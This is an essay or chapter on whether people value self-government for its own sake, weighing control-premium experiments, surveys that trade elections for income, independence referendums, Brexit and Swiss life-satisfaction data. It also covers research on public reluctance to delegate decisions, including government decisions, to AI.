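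In another version, people could leave the choice to a coin flip instead of a stranger. The average payment fell from 67 points to 33, and among the participants who had chosen most consistently, it was indistinguishable from zero. People therefore seem to pay in large part to avoid having another person choose for them. This supports Niko Kolodny's appeal to relational equality against Lovett and Zuehl, since a coin, like their legislative algorithm, is nobody's superior.

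In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann (2023) found something different in a similar experiment. Her participants mainly wanted to determine their own results, and they minded other people's involvement only when they could lose money. They also valued deciding more when the stakes and risks were high. Until someone explains why the two experiments' results differ, neither side can rely much on the coin result.

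### Teams

Self-government is collective, but most of these experiments study one person at a time. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a paper also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the Zurich game in Cologne with sixty principals who played alone and thirty teams of two. Team members could discuss their decisions by chat and had to agree on each one. The agents still played alone.

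The average premium was 17.0 per cent for principals who played alone, almost exactly the Zurich figure, and 17.6 per cent for teams. But the premium varied greatly from team to team. After the game, each member said whether they had felt excluded from the decisions or had given up at some point. In 21 teams, both members answered no to both questions. These "smooth" teams had an average premium of 8.6 per cent, and in four of the ten versions of the game it was too small to distinguish from zero. In the other nine teams, the average was 38.7 per cent.

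This result is disappointing for believers in joint authorship. The smooth teams talked more and agreed more easily, so they look more like people carrying out a shared intention. If they had experienced deciding together as good in itself, one would expect them to pay more for it than people playing alone, but they paid about half as much. Lovett and Zuehl could answer that two strangers playing for a few euros have little worth authoring. They could also say that authorship is good for people whether or not they would pay for it. That may be true, but then the size of the premium would not be evidence for or against their theory.

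It is unclear why the quarrelling teams had such high premiums. Two people who both badly want to be in charge are more likely to quarrel, so the desire for control may have caused the conflict. The members of these teams were also much more likely to confirm a minimum effort before discussing it, so some of their premium may be the result of poor coordination. There were only nine such teams, and Buffat and colleagues (2023) call this part of their analysis exploratory in the published version. It is therefore hard to conclude that citizens of most countries would put a high value on deciding just because they argue more than the smooth teams did. If the pattern is real, people are most attached to deciding together when they do it badly, which is roughly what a critic would expect if valuing self-government were a fetish.

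### Delegating to algorithms

In the health-budget case, everyone knows the machine would decide better. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, created a similar situation in two paid laboratory experiments, one on hiring and the other on forecasting. Each participant could delegate decisions to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they had information that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of AI may largely be a general wish to make one's own decisions.

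The participants in these experiments resisted both human and machine agents but resisted the human more, so they do not seem to have been protecting human authorship. Someone who accepted the foreign doctors' health budgets but rejected the machine's would be protecting it. Some participants may not have believed that the agents were better than they were, since the quiz experiment shows how easily people overrate themselves.

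People delegate more readily when they can take control back. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had participants set prices for competing firms. Before each period of several rounds, participants could hand the pricing to an algorithm designed to maximise their profits. One version of the experiment bound them to that choice for the whole period, while another let them override the algorithm at any time. Between 45 and 86 per cent delegated, and significantly more did so when they could override the algorithm.

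*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people rejected algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly alter the result. Some citizens who refuse the budget system might likewise accept it if the legislature could change a few lines each year. But the power to change a result also helps people correct mistakes, so wanting it does not show that they value control for its own sake.

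*Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a similar preference in a negotiation experiment. Participants preferred an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, although their preference did not match how well they did with each. Some who chose the adviser said they still had full control, while some who refused AI help altogether said they did not trust it. Wanting control and distrusting AI both lead people to keep decisions for themselves, but better evidence about the AI should change only the distrust.

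*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) notes that researchers now dispute whether people are hesitant about machine decisions by default. In an experiment by Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and a colleague (summarised in *trust in interactions with ai systems*), most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm choose lotteries for them by maximising expected value. Fewer would delegate to an algorithm that tried to choose what they would have chosen. This second result is discouraging for César Hidalgo's plan for personal lawmaking bots, though people may care less about controlling their bets than their laws.

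### What people pay for

The amounts in all these experiments were small. In Zurich, 100 points were worth six Swiss francs, and participants took home about 75 francs on average. A premium that doubles between two small stakes may not keep growing in proportion when the stake is somebody's life. Participants also mostly gave up their own money, whereas citizens who keep a worse health budget give up other people's lives as well as risking their own. Surveys about trading free elections for income come closer to politics, but we would need further argument to get from any of these figures to how much a society should give up for self-government.

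A more basic problem is that people will pay for things that are not worth having. J. J. C. Smart's sailors revered their almanack and would surely have paid to keep it. Critics who call self-government a fetish already expect people to give something up for it, so a control premium cannot refute them. The premium does make it less plausible that people keep control only because they have miscalculated, which is one version of the charge. Participants in the quiz experiment saw their own estimates of the odds on the screen as they chose, and many still accepted the worse bet.

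Part of the premium may also come from a taste for power over others. In the Zurich game, a principal who stayed in charge determined what the agent could earn. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy*, say that this game did not isolate a preference for autonomy, and cite an experiment by Pikulina and Tergiman in which people paid to determine what others received. The lower premium in games with more conflict suggests that the Zurich principals did not particularly enjoy overriding their agents, but it does not show that they were indifferent to power.

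Voters have power over one another too, and some of them may enjoy it. Bartling and colleagues quote Adam Smith, who told his students in the 1760s that a democracy of slaveholders would never abolish slavery, because its citizens loved dominating others and having everything done by their orders. Those slaveholders would probably have paid a great deal to keep deciding, but their willingness to pay would have been no reason to let them.

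## Surveys on trading elections for income

People in laboratories have given up small sums to keep control of a gamble, but nobody can pay them to give up free elections. Researchers therefore have to ask what it would take, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Adserà, Arenas and Boix report in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (2023) that when surveys simply ask people what kind of government they want, over 90 per cent in almost every country prefer democracy to alternatives such as military rule. But these respondents don't have to give anything up for democracy. When the World Values Survey made people choose between freedom and security, freedom came first in only five of more than sixty countries, according to the same researchers' *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (2026).

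### How the method works

Both papers use a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options, here imaginary societies, whose features vary at random. An American might see one society with free elections where she would earn $4,800 a month and another without them where she would earn $7,500. Each society also has its own health system, level of inequality and other features. She says which she would rather live in, rates both, and then does the same with another pair. Because a computer draws each feature separately, the societies with elections are on average no richer or more equal than the others. If people choose them more often, it must be because of the elections. She never has to explain her choices, which makes it less embarrassing to choose the higher income over elections.

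The researchers then express the value of elections as a willingness to pay, the extra personal income that would make an average respondent accept their loss:

willingness to pay = effect of free elections ÷ effect of an extra average income

In the 2026 study, Americans were 26.2 percentage points more likely to choose a society if it had free elections, and 21.0 points more likely if it came with extra personal income equal to the national average. The ratio is 1.25, so the average respondent would need an extra 125 per cent of average income, or about $7,500 a month, to make up for losing free elections.

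Despite its name, willingness to pay measures the extra income people would have to receive to accept losing elections. They would probably give up less than that to keep elections, because money matters less to people the more they have. Across the eight countries in the 2026 study, raising income from half the average to the average increased a society's rating by about half a point on a ten-point scale, while raising it from twice the average to two and a half times hardly changed the rating. South Africans rated a society about half a point lower if it had no free elections, so they seem to have thought this roughly as bad as falling from an average income to half of one. The usual calculation from the same ratings puts their willingness to pay at 70 per cent of average income.

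### Three countries and a narrow range of incomes

For the earlier study, Adserà and colleagues surveyed 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States in the autumn and winter of 2021–22. Each person rated societies shown in seven pairs. From these ratings, they estimated that the average respondent would need extra income worth 168 per cent of the national average in Brazil, 236 per cent in France and 219 per cent in the United States to accept losing free elections. Someone on an average income would have to earn about three times as much. Only French respondents valued anything else nearly as highly, putting public health insurance at 200 per cent.

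No respondent saw an offer of that size. Personal incomes in the survey ran from 0.8 to 1.25 times the average, so two societies could differ by at most 45 per cent of an average income, about a fifth of the French and American prices. The researchers measured how much people cared about these small differences and assumed that they would care proportionally more about large ones. The result also depends on using ratings. When Americans had to choose between societies instead, free elections made them over 50 percentage points more likely to pick a society, while an extra average income made them only around 10 points more likely. That would put the price at roughly five times the average income.

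These extrapolations could be too low or too high. Extra money matters less to richer people, so a straight line drawn from small sums should understate the income needed to compensate them. But respondents may also have ignored income differences too small to change their lives, which would make the price too high. The later study suggests that they did. It offered incomes from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the average, and extra income equal to the average affected Americans' choices about twice as much as before, while elections affected them about half as much. The American price calculated from the ratings fell to 110 per cent. The wider range of incomes may not explain the whole fall, because the later study also added safety to the list of features and Americans may have changed their minds in the three years between the surveys.

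### Eight countries

Adserà and colleagues ran the larger study online in the spring of 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of six countries, 1,200 in Argentina and 800 in Singapore. The Chinese and Indian samples came from cities. Each person compared eight pairs of societies, which differed in personal income, average income, inequality, free elections, public health care, whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead, and how often people were afraid to walk alone at night. The last two columns give the price of free elections as a percentage of average income.

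| Country | Effect of free elections on choice (points) | Effect of an extra average income on choice (points) | Price, from choices | Price, from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 48.0 | 24.5 | 196 | 186 |
| United States | 26.2 | 21.0 | 125 | 110 |
| Mexico | 28.8 | 27.6 | 104 | 96 |
| South Africa | 23.5 | 24.5 | 96 | 70 |
| Philippines | 18.5 | 23.8 | 78 | 62 |
| India (urban) | 9.9 | 17.2 | 58 | 61 |
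| Singapore | 14.6 | 33.6 | 43 | 49 |
| China (urban) | 8.9 | 33.9 | 26 | 31 |

Argentines wanted nearly twice the average income to give up free elections, and people in Chinese cities wanted about a quarter of it. Memories of military dictatorship probably don't fully explain Argentina's figure, since Filipinos also remember a dictatorship and wanted less than half as much as Argentines.

The countries rank in much the same order when the trade is for safety instead of income. Chinese respondents would have accepted the loss of elections for about 15 more days in every hundred on which they were not afraid to walk alone at night. Americans would have wanted about 46 more such days, and Argentines 98.

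The low figure for India is less certain than the one for China. Free elections moved Indian choices by only ten points, but Indian respondents also reacted weakly to several other features, including their own income. If some of them answered carelessly, the measured effects of elections and income would both have shrunk, but the ratio between them would still be about right, and by that ratio India ranks above Singapore. When the researchers reweighted the samples to match the population better, including by urban residence, the Indian price rose to 89 per cent, slightly above the Philippine one, while the Chinese price fell to 17. Some Chinese respondents may have been wary of saying in an online survey that they wanted free elections, although the format partly hides such preferences.

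All the prices are also much higher if we count only the first pair of societies each person saw. The American price is then 216 per cent, the Indian price 145 and the Chinese price 52, though these figures are imprecise because they rest on far fewer answers. Perhaps people began with the answer they thought they ought to give and became franker as they went on. Or perhaps they read the first pair carefully and then started skimming for the bigger salary. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the choice between them roughly doubles the value of elections in several countries.

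To see why people differ, the researchers used a statistical model to predict from each person's characteristics how much elections, income and safety would affect their choices. Country of residence accounted for 54 per cent of the explainable variation in the predicted effects of elections, but only 28 per cent for income and 30 per cent for safety. These percentages describe the model's predictions, not people's raw answers, and fitting the model separately in each country may make people from the same country look more alike than they are. Still, the desire for elections seems to vary by country, while the desire for money and safety seems much the same everywhere.

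Josiah Ober's view does not easily explain these differences between countries, because if governing exercised capacities common to all human beings, one might expect people everywhere to miss it about equally. He could answer that people can lack something good without missing it, and Mill predicted that the subjects of a despot would lose interest in public affairs. Anna Stilz's view explains the results more easily, since people may be much more inclined to see their institutions as a shared project in some countries than in others.

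### Elections, courts and newspapers

Governments that undermine democracy rarely abolish elections. They more often start by attacking judges and journalists, which people seem to mind less. In *The value of liberal democracy*, Ferrer, Hernández and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 13,000 people in Britain, Hungary, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden in 2024. Respondents considered imaginary countries that differed in what the respondent would earn, in whether elections were free and fair, and in whether the government censored critical media, restricted opposition protests, obeyed the courts, answered to parliament and kept to the law. Free and fair elections were worth 60 per cent of average income to respondents in Portugal, 71 in Britain, 72 in Hungary, 90 in Israel, 101 in Spain and 197 in Sweden. Parliamentary oversight was worth only 43 per cent in Spain and 13 per cent in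 Israel. The income amounts came from the 2023 study, so the higher values are probably extrapolations too.

In every country, respondents valued elections more than any of the other protections against bad rulers, such as courts and newspapers. This is some encouragement to defenders of self-government, because elections also let people choose their rulers. An instrumentalist can reply that elections are the best protection, because they are the surest way to remove a bad government.

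Ferrer and colleagues also simulated how large a rise in income would lead a majority to give up all five of the other principles at once. It would have to be larger than the rise needed for free elections, and in Sweden it would be about 500 per cent. Yet in many countries a majority would give up a single principle for a rise of around 50 per cent. A government that removed the principles one at a time would therefore meet less resistance than one that removed them together. A country could lose its self-government in the same way, by handing over the health budget for one modest gain, the school budget for another, and so on.

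This may help explain why Graham and Svolik reached a gloomier conclusion in *Democracy in America?*. They had Americans choose between candidates instead of societies, and concluded that Americans value democracy, "but not much". Undemocratic candidates seldom promise to abolish elections. They propose things that Ferrer and colleagues found people would accept for little in return, and they offer their supporters policies in exchange.

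### Safety, health and hardship

Income is a poor stand-in for what the health-budget system offers, which is fewer deaths. Chu, Williamson and Yeung (2025) come closer in *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?*, which also covers safety and health care. They asked about 1,000 people in each of Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States which of two countries they would prefer to be born and grow up in. Respondents preferred being poorer than most in a country with free elections to being richer than most in one without them, by four points. They were also reluctant to give up elections for more accessible health care. But they preferred a very safe country without free elections to a very dangerous one with them, by five points. People who had said beforehand that democracy was very important to them made this trade about as readily as other respondents.

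Many people put safety first when they think their own lives are at risk. It is less clear how great the risk has to be. Respondents still preferred a "somewhat dangerous" country with free elections to a very safe one without them. Chu and colleagues also acknowledge that an experiment by Neundorf and colleagues found little willingness to trade away democracy for lower crime. They suggest that the experiment's wording, "crime rates", may have seemed more abstract to people than danger.

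Chu and colleagues found surprisingly little difference between countries, including India, which is hard to reconcile with the eight-country results. They did not survey China or Singapore, where respondents in the eight-country study valued elections least relative to income. They also showed each respondent only three pairs, and Indians in the eight-country study valued elections much more in the first pair than across all eight pairs. If people give their most democratic answers early, a short survey will make countries look more alike.

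In the eight-country study, Americans cared more than twice as much about free elections as about having a public health system. In Singapore and urban China, the two had about the same effect on people's choices. But these respondents were choosing between having a public health system and not having one, while citizens who refuse the health-budget machine would still have a health system, though a less well-run one.

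In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked 3,358 people to make over a million choices among 126 aspects of well-being. Respondents put the greatest value on improvements in their family's well-being, their financial security and their health. In *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy*, a press notice about the research, Steigman (2025) asks whether readers would give up the ability to climb stairs for the assurance that their country upholds democratic freedoms, but does not report the respondents' answer. Even a full ranking would be hard to apply to the health budget, because the researchers measured the value of one more point on a scale from 0 to 100. A person in a secure democracy may care little about making it slightly more democratic and still be horrified at the thought of losing it.

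Hardship may also change what people want from politics. Mortenson and Nisbet (2025), in *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, asked 623 Americans to choose between imaginary democracies that differed in political equality, the rule of law, free expression and economic well-being. They concluded that people's support for the political principles weakens when people like them are poor. Some of their evidence is that respondents were less likely to choose a country with equal treatment under the law if people like them were poor there. That alone proves little, since poverty makes any country less attractive. A further test showed that the effects of the political features varied with economic conditions, but Mortenson and Nisbet accept that they cannot tell whether economic conditions changed the importance of the political features or the reverse. All the countries in the experiment were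 meant to be democracies, so it doesn't measure how much income people would give up for self-government.

### What people think they are giving up

In the studies by Adserà and colleagues, respondents read a single line about the loss of democracy, which said that there were no free elections to choose the national government. Many of them must have also thought of censorship, secret police and corrupt presidents. Even people who placed no value on self-government would want compensation for living with those.

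Adserà and colleagues think their estimates mostly capture "intrinsic" support for democracy, because the survey described incomes, inequality and health care separately. But their intrinsic reasons include guaranteeing people's rights and holding governments to account, which an instrumentalist would call valuable results. The researchers also concede that respondents may have seen elections as a way to keep other good things, such as public health care, in the future.

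It helps to split the price into two parts:

price of elections = value of governing ourselves + value of the better results we expect from elections

Only the first part corresponds to *s*, the direct value of governing oneself, and only as respondents see it. For people who expect elections to bring better government, the price is an upper limit on how much they value self-government apart from its results. An American price of 125 per cent is therefore compatible with an *s* of zero.

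People who expect elections to bring worse government put a lower price on them, so the price understates how much these people value governing themselves. In the eight-country study, respondents who believed that their fellow citizens were not ready for democracy valued elections less than others in the same country did. Some of the people in Chinese cities who put a low price on elections may like the idea of governing themselves but fear what their neighbours would vote for.

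Chu and colleagues went furthest towards separating how leaders gain power from how they govern. They told respondents how each country treated dissent, how corrupt its leaders were, whether those leaders had to respect courts and parliament, and how the country treated its minorities. Respondents were still 14 to 21 percentage points less likely to choose a country if its leaders came to power through unfair elections, a coup, inheritance or selection by an unelected elite. Repression reduced the likelihood by about 12 points, and weak checks on leaders by about 7. So the dislike of unelected rulers does not seem to be just a dislike of censorship and corruption.

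That is the best evidence in these surveys that people care about who governs them, not only how well. But it is not a good test, because the 14 to 21 points are an average over every combination of features, including countries that were also corrupt and repressive. The effect might be smaller in a free, safe and honest country with a hereditary ruler, which would be closer to Mill's good despotism. Even there, respondents could reasonably worry that the ruler's son would govern badly.

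The surveys also put respondents in the position of choosing where to live. An engineer who moves from Manila to Dubai for three times the salary has accepted life without elections, but she need not think the Philippines should abolish them. She may even be glad that her parents can still vote. She still has a self-governing country she could go back to, which citizens lose if they hand over their own government. A respondent might therefore want less money to move to a country without elections than to see elections end at home.

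### Human and machine officials

None of these experiments included questions about AI, but researchers who have asked about it have found a good deal of reluctance to let it make government decisions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment by Starke and Lünich in which Germans compared human and AI decision-makers in public administration. Participants considered AI decisions less legitimate overall and consistently regarded fully autonomous ones as illegitimate, but they objected less when AI supported human officials than when it replaced them. These findings are hard to reconcile with the IE University survey in which half of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI, but people may judge AI more favourably when they compare it with politicians than with civil servants.

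People may call an AI's decisions illegitimate because they expect it to make mistakes or because they could not appeal, rather than because they value human authorship. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) comes closer to the question of who governs, because its experiment measured whether people felt they were losing control. The 1,198 participants were given descriptions of decisions about tax, welfare and bail, made either by humans or by AI. The descriptions of AI decision-making either presented it favourably or drew attention to the government's dependence on it or to how far people could assess or contest its decisions. Participants then rated how far they agreed that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", and that anonymous forces beyond their control made the decisions affecting their lives.

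In one survey, 49 per cent of respondents wanted their government to use less AI, 32 per cent thought the present level about right and 19 per cent wanted more. Those who wanted less may have had any of the usual reasons, including doubts about whether the technology works. To measure how much people value who writes a policy, a survey would have to hold the policy's results constant. It could describe two health budgets, one written by a legislature and one by a machine, under which the same number of patients die. It could then ask which budget people prefer and how many extra deaths under that budget would change their minds. Adding a third budget, written by a panel of foreign doctors, would show whether people who rejected the machine's budget wanted human authorship or self-government.

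The answers would also depend on how much control people think they have now. Across all the groups, including those who read about human officials, average agreement with the two statements about losing control was almost 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who already feel that anonymous forces run their country may not think a machine would take much control from them.

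## Votes on independence and data on life satisfaction

People who answer a survey about imaginary societies don't have to live in the one they choose. Many peoples faced a similar choice in real life when the colonial empires broke up in the twentieth century, and some of their leaders said they would choose self-government even if foreigners would rule better.

### Danger and tranquillity

Kwame Nkrumah, who led the Gold Coast to independence as Ghana in 1957, founded a newspaper with the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". Rousseau had quoted a Polish nobleman's Latin version of the same thought in *The Social Contract*. *Nkrumah of Ghana speaks* (Kenworthy, 1959), a pamphlet of quotations, gives Nkrumah's sentence along with his reasons. He said that Ghanaians would make mistakes, but these would be their own to correct. As long as others ruled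 them, they would blame their rulers, and their sense of responsibility would remain dulled. An instrumentalist can accept these reasons, since Mill said much the same about the subjects of a despot.

Nkrumah did not expect independence to make his country worse off. In *Motion of Destiny*, Nkrumah (1953) asked the Gold Coast's Legislative Assembly to back independence and said that self-government "is not an end in itself" but a means to a good life for everyone. He also liked to tell his supporters that if they sought the political kingdom first, all else would follow.

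Manuel Quezon, president of the Philippines while it was still under American sovereignty, put the preference more strongly, saying he would rather have a government "run like hell by Filipinos" than one "run like heaven by Americans". Quezon (1939), in *Speech of President Quezon on Civil Liberties, December 9, 1939*, repeated the remark to students, this time rejecting government by "any foreigner". He said he first made it because Leonard Wood, then the American governor-general, was trying to undo what Filipinos had achieved under Wood's predecessor.

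A fuller version of the remark, which Sunday Punch's *Remembering Quezon* dates to about 1922, adds that "no matter how bad, a Filipino government might be improved". This makes the remark much less extreme, because someone who accepts a bad government expecting to be able to fix it is still thinking about results, only over a longer period. Quezon also told the students, to laughter, that he was not admitting that Filipinos would govern badly or Americans well. He said he had no objection to reconsidering independence if people feared that the country could not support or defend itself. But he called the idea that Filipinos would be less free under their own government close to treason.

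In December 1960, the UN General Assembly (1960) declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". No country voted against the declaration, and nine abstained. The Assembly also declared that colonialism holds back the development of the peoples under it, so the delegates were not asking anyone to choose poverty. But "never" covers cases where the worry about preparedness is sincere and correct. The Congo had become independent from Belgium that June with fewer than thirty university graduates, and within two weeks the army had mutinied and the richest province had seceded.

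A good instrumental argument still supports the rule. The Congo had so few graduates because Belgium had not educated more, and if a colonial power could stay until its subjects were ready for independence, it would have a reason not to educate them.

Guinea's voters came closest to knowing what they would lose by choosing independence. In September 1958, Charles de Gaulle let France's African colonies vote on whether to join a new French Community, and made clear that any colony voting no would become independent at once and lose French aid. The Guinean leader Ahmed Sékou Touré told him that Guineans preferred "poverty in freedom to riches in slavery", and about 95 per cent of voters voted no. French officials left within weeks, taking files and equipment. Every other colony voted yes, and most of those became independent two years later on much better terms with France. Guinea's voters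 therefore gave up a lot to become independent only about two years sooner, though they could not have known that.

They also got less self-government than they might have hoped for. Touré ruled as a dictator until he died in 1984, and thousands of people died in his prisons. Nkrumah made Ghana a one-party state in 1964. Guineans had replaced foreign rulers with a Guinean one, but they did not control him either. Some of those who voted for independence may have cared mainly about having rulers of their own nationality, which is different from wanting a say in how they were ruled.

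### Votes to stay dependent

Other territories have turned independence down, or failed to reach the majority they needed for more self-government:

| Vote | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bermuda, 1995 | 26 | 74 |
| Tokelau, 2006 | 60 | 40 |
| Tokelau, 2007 | 64 | 36 |
| New Caledonia, 2018 | 43 | 57 |
| New Caledonia, 2020 | 47 | 53 |
| New Caledonia, 2021 | 3.5 | 96.5 |

Bermuda was richer per head than Britain, and much of its income came from foreign insurance companies that independence might have driven away. It had also run most of its own internal affairs since 1968. Independence would have added control over foreign policy, defence and a few other matters, so a Bermudian could have valued self-government a good deal and still voted no. The result also understates support for independence, because the main pro-independence party wanted a general election to settle the question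 and told its supporters not to vote.

Tokelau, three atolls with about 1,500 people, voted twice on whether to stop being a dependency of New Zealand and govern itself in free association with it. Tokelauans would have kept their New Zealand citizenship, and New Zealand, which pays for most of their public services, promised to go on helping. A clear majority voted yes both times, but the rules required two-thirds, and the second vote fell 16 votes short, so Tokelau remains a dependency. Under the terms offered, the change would not have made Tokelauans poorer, but those who voted no may have doubted that New Zealand would keep paying for a country it no longer ran.

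Much more money was at stake in New Caledonia, where French spending amounts to roughly a sixth of the economy. Opponents of independence emphasized this, but people voted more by community than by financial calculation. In 2018, about three-quarters of voters in the mostly Kanak Northern Province chose independence, while about three-quarters in the richer Southern Province, where most people of European descent live, rejected it. The north depends on French money too, so many Kanaks were probably willing to lose some of it. Others may have thought that an independent country would earn more from its nickel mines. The 2021 result is weak evidence of what voters wanted, because most supporters of independence boycotted the vote after France refused to postpone it during a deadly wave of Covid.

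The New Caledonians who voted no may not have been giving up self-government for money either. Many of them see themselves as French and believe they already govern themselves, along with everyone else in France. The two sides disagreed about which people should govern, the question Anna Stilz raised by imagining that France annexed Libya. In 2024, riots broke out over a French plan to let more recent arrivals vote in local elections.

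The same thing happened in the Comoros, a group of islands off East Africa. In 1974 the islands voted overwhelmingly for independence from France, except for Mayotte, where nearly two-thirds voted against, largely because they feared rule by the other islands. France kept Mayotte, which is now several times richer than its neighbours, and people from the independent islands drown trying to reach it in small boats. Few of those who attempt the crossing can think that independence makes up for being so much poorer, but like the engineer who moves from Manila to Dubai, they may still want their country to be independent.

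### Brexit

The case with the best data is the referendum of June 2016, in which Britain voted to leave the European Union by 51.9 per cent to 48.1. Britain was already independent and had ministers and elected members in the EU's institutions, so staying would not have meant living under a foreign despot. But other member states could outvote it, and many people minded that.

Ashcroft (2016), in *How the United Kingdom voted on Thursday… and why*, surveyed 12,369 people on the day of the EU referendum, after they had voted. Among Leave voters, 49 per cent said their main reason was the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK. Only 6 per cent said it was trade and the economy. These figures probably overstate the principle's importance a little, since three of the four reasons Ashcroft reports were about control of some kind. A third of Leave voters chose control over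 immigration and borders, and some of them must have cared less about who set the rules than about having fewer immigrants.

Most Leave voters did not think they had to choose between self-government and money, so the vote is weaker evidence than it seems that millions of people put self-government first. In the same poll, 69 per cent of Leave voters said the decision might make the country a bit better or worse off, but probably wouldn't make much difference either way. Among Remain voters, 77 per cent thought the wrong decision could be disastrous. So the people who expected leaving to do serious harm mostly voted against it. Some Leave voters may have wanted to leave so much that they talked themselves into believing it would do little harm. If so, they might have accepted a bigger loss than their answers suggest.

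In a 2017 YouGov poll, 61 per cent of Leave voters said that significant damage to the economy would be a price worth paying for Brexit, and 20 per cent said it would not. They split almost evenly, 39 per cent to 38, on whether Brexit would be worth losing their own job or a relative's.

This does not prove that most Leave voters valued self-government above prosperity. 34 per cent of Remain voters said that significant damage would be worth it to stay in the EU, and they were not trying to win back any powers for Britain. Nearly a fifth of Remain voters said that significant damage after leaving would be worth it to teach Leave politicians and voters a lesson. By 2017 people on both sides had become attached to winning, and they could tell a survey that they would accept damage without having to bear it.

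The actual damage now looks considerable. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimate that by 2025 Brexit had made the British economy 6 to 8 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. Very roughly, that is £3,000 a year for every person in the country. They reached the figure in two ways:

- They compared Britain's growth after 2016 with that of up to 33 similar countries, averaging five ways of weighting them. One of these, a synthetic control, picks the mix of countries whose economies together best matched Britain's before the vote.
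- They compared British firms that had depended heavily on the EU for customers, supplies or workers with firms that had not. If Brexit did harm, the dependent firms should have done worse after 2016, and they did.

Each method partly makes up for the other's weakness. Estimates of Brexit's effect from comparing countries can include the effects of anything else that hit Britain harder than its neighbours, such as Covid. Comparing firms avoids most of this problem, but it misses damage to firms that never dealt with the EU but had customers who did, so its estimate is probably too low.

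Julian Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the ‘Economic Impact of Brexit’*, objects that the comparison relies too heavily on the United States, which has had cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and an AI boom. Jessop has a point, since the United States makes up 61 per cent of the synthetic control and Britain's growth per head has been close to that of France and Germany. But Britain also did worse under the other four weightings, and the comparison of firms does not involve the United States. Other estimates are mostly somewhat lower. The Miami Herald's *How Brexit is estimated to have hit the UK economy*, a Reuters summary from June 2026, lists estimates from two forecasters. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, puts the long-run loss at 4 per cent of productivity, and the National Institute of Economic and Social Research puts the loss at 5 to 6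 per cent of GDP per head by 2035.

Economists had warned of a similar loss, with an average forecast around the time of the vote of about 4 per cent in the long run, according to Bloom and colleagues. Leave voters had heard the warnings but most did not believe them, so the loss they ended up with was not one they had agreed to accept.

Peter Kellner (2026), in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum*, reports that 58 per cent of the public think Britain was wrong to leave and 29 per cent think it was right, the lowest figure YouGov has recorded. In September 2026, YouGov found that 59 per cent would support rejoining, including 27 per cent of those who had voted to leave. Before Britain left, the pollster John Curtice found in *Concern about the economic consequences of Brexit* that worry about the economy was already changing minds, while annoyance at how the government was handling the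 negotiations changed few. This is what one would expect if people had wanted control at little economic cost and then found that the cost was high.

The remaining supporters are more interesting, because they have had ten years to see what happened. For YouGov's *In their own words* (2026), an AI interviewer asked people to explain their views, and those who still thought Brexit was right most often mentioned sovereignty. One man said that the economic effects mattered less to him than being free of Brussels. He seems to be knowingly putting self-government ahead of the economy. Others blamed the weak economy on Covid and the war in Ukraine, or complained that politicians had wasted the powers they won back, so they may not think that self-government made them worse off. The share of Britons who accept that it did and would choose it again must be well below 29 per cent.

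How much people care about control also depends on whether the question reminds them of it. King's College London's *The Brexit vote 10 years on* (2026) describes a survey of 2,245 people in which 53 per cent would let EU citizens live and work in Britain in return for access to the single market, but 52 per cent preferred full control over immigration to a closer relationship with the EU. Some people must have given both answers. They may want both things and notice whichever one the question mentions, rather than being confused, but no single figure for how much Britons would give up for control could fit both answers.

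If Britons decide that Brexit was a mistake, they can apply to rejoin the EU, although the other members would have to agree and might not offer the old terms. The ten-year grant in the health-budget case includes no similar option.

### Swiss citizens and foreigners

Votes show what people chose, but not whether governing themselves made their lives better. *Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) uses what people say about their own lives to try to measure procedural utility, the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, apart from its result.

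Switzerland suits this purpose because its 26 cantons give citizens very different powers. In some, a modest number of signatures can force a referendum on a new law or a large item of spending, while in others it is much harder. Frey and Stutzer scored citizens' power in each canton from 1 to 6 and used interviews from the early 1990s in which just over 6,000 residents rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. In an earlier paper, *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), they had found that people were happier where citizens had more power. One extra point on the 1-to-6 scale was associated with an increase of about 2.8 percentage points in the share of people giving their lives the top score, about the same as moving from the lowest income band to the next.

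This alone does not reveal any procedural utility, because cantons with more referendums might just have better policies. So Frey and Stutzer compared citizens with resident foreigners, who live under the same policies but cannot vote on them:

- citizens' gain from stronger rights = better results + procedural utility
- foreigners' gain from stronger rights = better results

Subtracting foreigners' gain from citizens' gain leaves procedural utility. As an invented example, suppose citizens average 8.4 in a canton with strong rights and 8.0 in one with weak rights, while foreigners average 7.7 and 7.6. Citizens gain 0.4 and foreigners 0.1, so the other 0.3 would be procedural utility. Frey and Stutzer estimated that citizens gained roughly three times as much as foreigners, which would mean that most of the benefit came from having stronger rights and not from better policies.

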